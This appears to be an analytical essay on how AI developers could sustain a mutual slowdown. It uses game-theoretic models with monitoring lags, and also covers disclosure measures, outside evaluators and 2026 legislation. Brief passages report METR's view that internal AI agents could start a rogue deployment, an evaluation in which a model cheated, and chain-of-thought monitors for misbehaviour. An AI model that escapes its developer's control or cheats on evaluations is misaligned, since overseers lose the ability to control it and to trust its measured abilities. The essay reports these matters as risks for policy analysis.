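The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that a large index provider added the shares to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them, so it is impossible to tell how much the essay contributed to the rise. But if a delay does a company no harm, a rival can't infer much from it about what the company would sacrifice if pausing would do it serious harm.

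Anthropic delayed without waiting for anyone else, which fits Powell's argument well enough if it expected to lose little by doing so, as in the example with s at 0.2. Six weeks may be about as long as a leader can stop without a deal. A delay of most of a year while rivals kept training would be harder to explain.

OpenAI's statement on the same day was more explicit about what the company did not know. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Earlier in November, Altman had called for shared safety standards because companies understood too little about one another's practices, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. So the companies lack both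 information about each other's caution and a way to enforce a limit. OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, but UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what would happen to a company that went ahead without doing so.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics explain these statements more simply, saying that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

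Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. Bargaining theory adds to this suspicion, because a leader that expects its rivals to catch up gains from any limit that preserves the current order, and so has a reason to ask for one when its lead is greatest. Rivals may therefore take the request as a sign that the leader is worried about its position.

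The critics gained more evidence in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News reports that one of the company's senior lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei said federal law should set a minimum and let states set stricter rules.

Albergotti thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say about the danger. The economist Alex Tabarrok, as summarised by UA.News, argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and much of the public distrusts the industry. Neither reply fully answers the charge, because a sincere company can still write rules that suit it, and open debate can still end in a law whose details only lobbyists have read. But a rule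 that benefits Anthropic may also make AI safer.

On 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, everyone would know that the calls for pacing were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause partly meet that challenge. But a company could pause briefly to win favourable rules that last for years, so the terms of the rules are better evidence of its motives than the pause.

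Amodei has asked for two measures that would affect developers differently. Requiring every developer to have licensed auditors and permanent on-site evaluators would favour the companies already in front, because these would take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. Stopping models at a capability threshold until their safeguards are adequate would hold up the leader first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi, raises a problem with Anthropic's strategy that would remain even if nobody suspected its motives. Anthropic hopes to spread good practices by competing at the front, but its presence there gives other developers a reason to go faster.

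## How hidden internal progress limits a mutual slowdown

Developers could keep to a common limit without a contract or a court if each expected the others to speed up as soon as it broke the limit. This threat works only if the others find out in time. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that a mutual slowdown would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes coordination hard. Their September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, discussed earlier, also works out how much hidden progress a mutual slowdown can survive.

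### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the September model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes, may rise as the leading firm moves further above the threshold, but in the simplest case it does not depend on the distance.

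A firm with capability x whose rival has capability y earns profits at the rate e^(αx − βy). As before, α is the gain from the firm's own progress, and β is the smaller loss from its rival's. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and both firms start level on the threshold with profits of 1 per unit of time. If both keep to the speed of safety, their profits grow at rate 0.5 without any danger, and the stream is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, to each firm. If both race, their profits grow at rate 1, but they face a constant hazard λ, so the stream is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ). This is 0.345 if λ = 0.9 and 0.435 if λ = 0.3, so both firms prefer the speed of safety at the higher hazard and racing at the lower one.

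### Slowing together and slowing alone

Fudenberg and Koh compare two pairs of strategies. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and advance at speed g once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to close the gap and the leader chooses its best response.

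Either pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. Whether each pair meets this condition depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risk. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard equals it.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
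|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

The lower cutoff, which appeared earlier, is the profit growth that the firms lose by slowing together. Below it, pacing can't last, because either firm can go at full speed and get at least the value of mutual racing, whatever its rival does.

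The upper cutoff is what a firm loses by slowing alone. It gives up growth of (1 − g)α, and its rival's continued progress still reduces its profits. A leader that slows to the speed of safety removes the danger until its rival catches up. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader therefore gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows.

Between the cutoffs, both firms want a slowdown, but a firm that slows alone may gain nothing. Suppose the firms are level, the hazard is 0.9, and one slows to speed g while the other races. The racing firm takes the lead and keeps the danger as high as before, while the slower firm's profits stop growing. Slowing is worth 0.26 to the slower firm, whereas racing would have been worth 0.345.

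A leader has more influence, but its payoff still depends on what the follower does later. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same profits and an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead. If the leader paces until the follower draws level, and the follower then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. If the follower instead joins it in pacing, the leader gets about 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17% likely to join in.

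The leader can't tell from watching the follower close the gap whether it intends to match the leader's pace or overtake, because it would race until it drew level in either case. For example, if Chinese developers kept going at full speed during an American slowdown, that would not yet show that they rejected a common limit.

A large lead can also rule out a slowdown, even if the follower would certainly reciprocate. The leader loses the extra profits from being in front if it lets the follower catch up. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold accepts that loss only if its lead is below about 0.29, and at a hazard of 0.6 only if its lead is below about 0.04. In this model, evidence that two developers are almost level makes pacing easier to start, although the same evidence made the one-shot race more dangerous.

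Pacing also has to start early enough. If two tied firms are above the threshold, they face the hazard throughout the pause that would let safety catch up. At a hazard of 0.9, they pause only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance they would cover by racing for 0.12 units of time. If they are further above it, they race forever, even when following the pacing strategy.

Pacing is also not always best for the firms. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm's profits grow fast enough while it races alone, both firms can earn more on average by taking turns, with one developing while the other waits. But taking turns carries some risk of disaster. The firms may therefore prefer a deal that is less safe than another they could also have kept.

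### What a firm can do before anyone notices

So far, each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. But real developers build models months before they release them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that whatever a firm builds today stays hidden for a fixed time L, the monitoring lag. It becomes visible to the rival, earns profits and creates danger only after that time has passed.

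Suppose both firms have promised to pace at speed g, and each will race forever if it sees the other break the promise. If one firm cheats by going at full speed, which is 1, its rival stays at g until it notices, which takes time L. By then the cheat has built a lead of L(1 − g). The rival then races too, but it can't go faster than full speed, so the lead lasts until a disaster ends the race.

Cheating pays if this lead is worth more than the safety it destroys. In the example, the value of the cheat's profits shrinks at rate a = 1.5 + λ before the rival responds: 3 for discounting plus λ for the hazard, minus 2 for the cheat's own growth, plus 0.5 for the rival's slow progress. After the rival starts racing, the rate is b = 2 + λ, because the rival's progress now counts for 1 instead of 0.5. Adding up the two periods gives the value of cheating:

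B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b).

If the lag is zero, cheating is worth 1/b, the value of mutual racing. As the lag grows, the value of cheating rises towards 1/a, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. At L*, the longest lag at which pacing survives, cheating is worth exactly 0.4, the same as pacing.

At a hazard of 0.9, a is 2.4 and b is 2.9, so the condition is 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L) = 0.4. This gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232 and a lag of about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, a is 2.1 and b is 2.6, so the condition is 0.4762 − 0.0916e^(−2.1L) = 0.4. This gives e^(−2.1L) = 0.832 and a lag of about 0.09.

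| Hazard | Value of mutual racing | Longest tolerable lag | Cheat's lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | Pacing fails at any lag | – |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.339 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | No limit | – |

Below a hazard of 0.5, pacing fails at every lag because both firms would rather race. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can survive any lag because a firm gains nothing by cheating, even if it is never discovered. Transparency matters between these two values, especially when the hazard is only moderately above 0.5. Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the tolerable lag about seven times as long.

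The length of one time unit in this example depends on how fast profits grow. If racing together raised both firms' profits by about 10% a year, one unit would be ten years, and the lags of 0.61 and 0.09 would be about six years and just under eleven months. If it doubled their profits every year, one unit would be about 17 months, and the lags would be about ten and a half months and less than seven weeks. In the second case, the firms would also be very impatient, valuing a dollar of profit two years away at less than two cents. Nobody has estimated these rates for real developers, so the example can show what makes hidden progress more tolerable but not how much of it is safe.

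Faster safety progress raises the tolerable lag. If safety advances at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.6 triples to about 0.28, and at a hazard of 0.9 any lag is tolerable. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 also raises the tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.9, from 0.61 to 0.98, because more patient firms give more weight to the danger that follows a short period of high profits.

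A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two firms can end up racing at any lag, even when the hazard is high, because slowing down doesn't reduce the danger if an equally advanced rival keeps racing. Each firm will pace only if it expects the other to. Public statements might help create that expectation, although they did nothing for the developer that merely claimed to be strong. A weak developer wants its rival to believe a false claim of strength, but two firms that both prefer pacing and can soon detect cheating have less reason to lie about their plans. The joint endorsements of September 2026 could have had some value for this reason, even though they weren't binding.

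### When a firm cannot restart

In the September model, a firm that has slowed down can speed up again. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, instead assumes that stopping is irreversible because rebuilding teams and infrastructure would be too expensive. A firm that stops still earns money from what it has already built. In this model, the danger comes only from further development, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

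If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition can carry them only to a fixed ceiling, the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed that its rival's technology would advance no further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

This argument fails when news of a stop is delayed. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random time. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and faces the same danger as before. In the paper's numerical example, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and a hazard of 1, each firm gets a payoff of 10 if both stop immediately and only about 1.2 if both race forever. Yet if the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, racing forever is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping first.

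Faster detection rules out the endless race in this example, but it creates a war of attrition in which each firm wants the other to stop first. Both therefore go past the ceiling, though not far, because a firm gains little by outlasting a rival that will soon find out and follow. Once detection is fast enough, the largest expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average detection delay.

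Faster news can also do harm when firms doubt each other's intentions. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and that otherwise the rival will never stop, whatever it learns.

| Average time before news of a stop arrives | What two willing firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Stop together at once, or race forever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Only race forever |
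| Less than 0.56 | Stop, although some risk of an endless race may remain |

If a firm learns slowly whether its rival has stopped, it takes a large risk by racing until it finds out, so it may prefer to stop at the agreed time. If it learns faster, checking is less risky, and both firms keep racing while each waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. A firm gains by stopping first only if the news arrives faster still, because a willing rival will then follow almost at once.

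Even then, the guarantee is weak at this level of trust. With an average delay of 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's result shows only that the chance of two willing firms racing forever is at most about 90%. If each firm thought its rival had a 50% chance of being willing, that upper limit would be below 1%. A modest improvement in monitoring between developers that deeply distrust each other could therefore be worse than no improvement.

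In the September model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. The difference is probably because a firm whose rival cheats can resume racing, so it risks less by going first, and because neither firm suspects the other of being unable to stop. Anthropic's six-week delay is closer to the September model, since the company can restart whenever it likes. A treaty that required developers to dismantle data centres would be closer to *Racing to Ruin*, and each party would have more reason to insist on seeing the other go first.

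### More rivals and less agreement about danger

There are more than two developers, and extra rivals have two opposing effects. Suppose a third firm's progress hurts each firm's profits as much as the second's does, and both rivals respond to cheating after the same lag. A straightforward extension of the formula for B(L) then raises the tolerable lag from 0.61 to 0.70 at a hazard of 0.9, and from 0.09 to 0.28 at a hazard of 0.6. Cheating is less attractive because the cheat would then race against two firms instead of one. Fudenberg and Koh did not prove this for the September model, though they sketch how the ceiling under perfect monitoring in *Racing to Ruin* would extend to any number of firms.

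A slowdown pact among many developers works only if all of them keep it. If each of four rivals is 90% likely to comply, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four comply is 66%. The pact must also allow for the longest delay before others can see a developer's progress, which is the delay for the developer that is hardest to observe. On balance, having more firms probably makes a mutual slowdown harder, but that is a judgment about real developers and not a result of the model.

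The firms in the September model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, found that a climate treaty can easily keep countries below the level of emissions that triggers a catastrophe if they know that level and avoiding the catastrophe is worth far more than it costs. Coordination typically collapses if they are unsure where the threshold is. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect.

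This result may carry over only partly. A country that knows the threshold can see when a little more pollution would push everyone past it, and uncertainty makes that harder to see. Fudenberg and Koh's result doesn't require a sudden jump in risk, since pacing can also be an equilibrium when the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises gradually beyond it. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms don't even need to know exactly where disaster would strike, as long as they agree on the odds of reaching that point with each further step. The bigger problem for AI developers is likely to be that they can't define what keeping pace with safety means. If one developer thinks its new model is within the limits and a rival thinks it is far beyond them, the rival may mistake an honest disagreement for cheating.

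Disagreement about the size of the danger is easier to add to the example. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, and each knows the other's estimate. The first would keep its promise at any lag up to 0.61, but the second would cheat at any lag above 0.09, so 0.09 is the limit for both. If the second firm put the hazard at 0.4, it would race even if the first could see everything it did. Whether pacing is possible therefore depends on the least worried developer. Evidence about danger could do more to persuade that developer than evidence about anyone's capability.

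### What hidden models do before release

Fudenberg and Koh assume that an internal model does nothing until its developer deploys it, but real internal models already help write code and run experiments. Suppose a developer that cheats can use its hidden models to advance at 1.5 times full speed until its rival responds, after which both race at normal speed. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating then becomes worthwhile at a lag of about 0.12 instead of 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, it becomes worthwhile at a lag of about 0.03. These figures come from a rough extension of the example, but the direction of the effect is fairly certain: the more a developer gains from a model before releasing it, the less secrecy a mutual slowdown can withstand.

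Danger from internal models can make secret cheating less attractive. METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, so a hidden model may threaten its own developer well before any customer uses it. If the hazard in the example began as soon as a firm's internal model passed the threshold, a cheating firm would have to survive the whole lag before it gained anything extra. Ordinary cheating at speed 1 would then never be worthwhile at a hazard of 0.6 or 0.9, however long the lag. The danger deters a developer only if the developer recognises it, and one that believes it can control its internal models will expect the extra speed and ignore the risk.

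The lag is also fixed in the September model, but a developer can choose to keep an AI model hidden for longer. While most of the benefit comes from customers, hiding the AI model means losing revenue. As more of the benefit comes from using it in research, the developer gives up less by hiding it, so lags may grow just as secrecy becomes more dangerous. This is conjecture, since neither paper lets firms choose how long to hide their AI models.

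Finally, the rival in the September model sees exactly what happened once the lag has passed. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted the model's cheating, which suggests that current measurements are far less exact. Such errors should make pacing harder, because a rival that misses a speedup responds too late, while one that wrongly infers a speedup may start a permanent race. Developers could respond to a suspicious result with a short burst of speed instead, but a milder punishment would also deter less.

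Unpredictable timing of discovery, by contrast, may help sustain pacing. The value of cheating rises quickly over the first part of the lag and more slowly afterwards, so a cheat loses more from being caught early than it gains from being caught late. If a rival had the same chance of discovering the cheating at every moment, pacing in the example would hold up to an average lag of about 1.38 at a hazard of 0.9, more than twice the limit for a fixed lag. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit would rise only from 0.088 to 0.096. An outside evaluator who could inspect internal models without warning would make the timing of discovery unpredictable and also shorten the lag.

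## How disclosure can be made credible and tied to a commitment

An outside evaluator can make a mutual slowdown easier to keep only if rivals believe its reports and a developer that breaks the limit loses something by doing so. The first condition concerns private information and the second concerns commitment. In the autumn of 2026, developers tried several forms of disclosure, most of which did more to address private information than commitment.

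### A common measure of progress

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of how well the company's models learn to predict text during pretraining. The Hindustan Times notes that leading developers usually guard such measurements as trade secrets.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. A language model processes a text one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted the correct token with certainty would score zero.

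OpenAI measured this on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The Free Press Journal lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with each level. The third column below converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What appeared at this level |
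|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | OpenAI expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

Pachocki prefers this measure because tests of particular tasks go out of date quickly. It is also useful to rivals because a developer can calculate it for an unreleased model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to its next internal model. Benchmarks of released models could not have shown that last gap.

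Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz interprets them as showing that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. That would help a rival decide how much to invest in pretraining.

A disclosure can put a developer at a disadvantage without proving anything. A weak developer could publish a low number as easily as a strong one, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun this test because the code is private. The figures are believable mainly because OpenAI's released models are strong and because an employee or evaluator might expose a false figure.

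Pachocki also proposed that developers commit to limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. His example of a sufficient improvement is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) notes that he gave neither a value for the first limit nor a date. So far, OpenAI has disclosed some private information, but no developer has made the proposed commitment.

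### What perplexity misses

Pachocki himself listed several of the measure's weaknesses, including that developers use different data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 characters of code, which one developer's tokeniser splits into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. If the values of −ln p add up to 190 for each model, the first scores 0.76 and the second 0.95, which would put the second behind GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens gives 0.19 for both.

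Differences in data are harder to correct. OpenAI's models may predict OpenAI's code well partly because they trained on similar code. A fair comparison would need a text that no developer had seen, and developers could train on that text once they had seen it. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from the way it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

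A more serious fault is that perplexity doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI built its far more capable reasoning models, yet its pretraining score hardly moved. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. A developer waiting at such a limit could keep improving its models through later training and longer reasoning.

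It is also unclear where to set a limit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this was not obvious in advance and says OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that will appear next. The lowest achievable score is also unknown, so progress could look slow near that minimum even as small improvements in score brought large increases in ability.

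It may be possible to forecast abilities without using perplexity. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that, for a fixed ratio of training data to model size, a simple power law relates the training budget directly to accuracy on several popular benchmarks. But accuracy on popular benchmarks is easier to forecast than a new ability to evade monitoring, because researchers already know what they are looking for.

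Reactions were mostly favourable. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was unsure it was the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had.

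No rival appears to have published comparable figures. The Hindustan Times found none, and on 30 November Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish them. He wrote that Anthropic prefers capability tests but had not named a specific alternative measure.

Agreeing on a measure is a bargaining problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes a game in which two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If one friend visibly chooses first, the other follows, but if they choose repeatedly, either may refuse to go along for a while in the hope of getting their preferred concert later. The article is about making developers' AI systems compatible, but developers choosing a measure are in much the same position. OpenAI has chosen first, but Anthropic can hold out because they face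 the same choice again with every new model.

### Letting outsiders in

Evaluators inside a company could provide the check that OpenAI's figures lack. In his September essay, Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise about pacing. They would have ongoing access, as employees do, and would examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this arrangement without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

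The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation and that it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A rival developer has good reason to agree, because it would be relying on a firm that could lose a client by reporting problems.

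In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that its own risk assessors use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can describe what it removed and say whether it agreed. At that point, OpenAI had promised an equivalent arrangement but had not yet carried it out.

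These terms are much better than those for ordinary outside testing, but six people can't watch everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Zvi Mowshowitz later wrote that developers were not providing the full access they had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

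METR had already completed a separate investigation of Anthropic, which shows how much an outside investigator with inside access can learn. For 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw three unreleased models, whose training had finished between July and October. Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

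A rival could not have established from released models that the pace was accelerating. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded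 the public report understated the acceleration overall.

That difference matters because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A reader of the private report would have been more worried than a reader of the public one, although the public one was not false.

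Evaluators like these can greatly reduce the problem of private information. They can only partly solve the commitment problem, because they can detect a broken promise but can't punish it.

### What the law requires

Legislation can penalize developers for staying silent or making false statements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, covers unreleased models more directly than most laws do. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. Because the office keeps the summaries confidential, developers can report these risks to the government without revealing them to rivals.

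SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer's claims about that risk are no longer entirely cheap talk. It also requires a developer to follow its own published framework, which is a modest form of commitment. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes a justification, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares in November. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the act and keeps a separate policy that it treats as its real one.

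New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly follows California's law. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Anthropic supported both laws and SB 315, a transparency bill in Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The European Union's AI Act mainly requires developers of unreleased models to notify the European Commission. They must do so within two weeks after a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or after they learn that it will. Most other duties, such as reporting serious incidents, begin when the developer puts the model on the European market. A company that used a powerful model only for its own research could therefore avoid many of them.

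None of these laws reveals one developer's strength to another or sets a common limit on capability. By June 2026 Anthropic itself thought them insufficient, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough because AI is advancing so quickly. The company proposed that the largest developers publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, and that a government agency be able to block dangerous models. Since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, a six-monthly report would often be out of date on how far ahead a developer was.

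### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements, according to UA.News. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban a release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, and would stop models at set levels of capability until their safeguards were adequate.

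Under the speed limit, a developer that completed a significantly more powerful model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, with narrow exceptions for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own voluntary wait lasts only 14 days, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei's view that even this prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one.

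The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly short. He optimistically supposes that six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

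These totals assume that each generation has to wait for the previous one. Within about three months, Anthropic finished training the three models that METR saw. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, its researchers would have kept using a model one or two generations behind the newest while training continued. That would reduce the benefit of automation without stopping it.

The wait could also make secret progress less attractive. In the earlier example, a slowdown was much harder to sustain when a cheating developer could use its hidden models to speed up its research. If the wait lasts at least as long as outsiders need to notice a new model, a developer that obeys it can't use the model to speed up its research before outsiders know about it. An evaluator could check compliance by looking at which teams had used the model, which is simpler than judging whether a company is keeping pace with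 safety. Compliance would be harder to judge for projects that a developer described as safety work but that also improved capabilities.

A law like this would address both problems, because inspectors would look inside the company and a regulator could stop it. But it would bind only developers under American jurisdiction, and Congress has not passed it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would need similar inspections, since a regulator would still have to find out what each company had built.

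### Revealing only if the other side does

OpenAI published its perplexity figures without getting anything in return. It could have offered to publish them only if Anthropic and Google did too. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) works out how much conditional disclosure of this kind could achieve under ideal circumstances.

Suppose two countries are on the brink of war, and country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and country 1 could then attack there. Without that knowledge, country 1 would not risk the attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. This prevents the usual unravelling,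 in which the strong disclose their strength and anyone who stays silent is assumed to be weak. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it demands more than a strong country would accept, and if country 2 is in fact strong, they fight.

In the proposed solution, each side submits a "commitment device" that sets out what that side will do and reveal, depending on the other side's device. Country 2's device reveals everything if country 1's device commits country 1 to a fair division and no attack. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes country 1. Country 1's device keeps to the division only if country 2's device reveals the truth.

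The same approach works for developers A and B. As before, A thinks B is weak with probability 0.7. Suppose an inspection would reveal one of B's training methods as well as its strength. Without a commitment device, B stays silent and A makes its bold demand for 0.9. With one, A promises not to use the method, and to take 0.88 if the inspection shows that B is weak and 0.55 if strong.

| | Without a device | With a device |
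|---|---|---|
| A's average payoff | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| A weak B's payoff | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| A strong B's payoff | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Chance of a race | 30% | 0% |

A and both types of B do better under these terms, and none of them gains by backing out. If B refused the terms, A would go back to demanding 0.9, which would leave a weak B with 0.10 and a strong B with 0.40. If A refused, B would reveal nothing and race, and A would get 0.61 on average. A weak B would prefer to pass for a strong one and collect 0.45, but the inspection prevents it.

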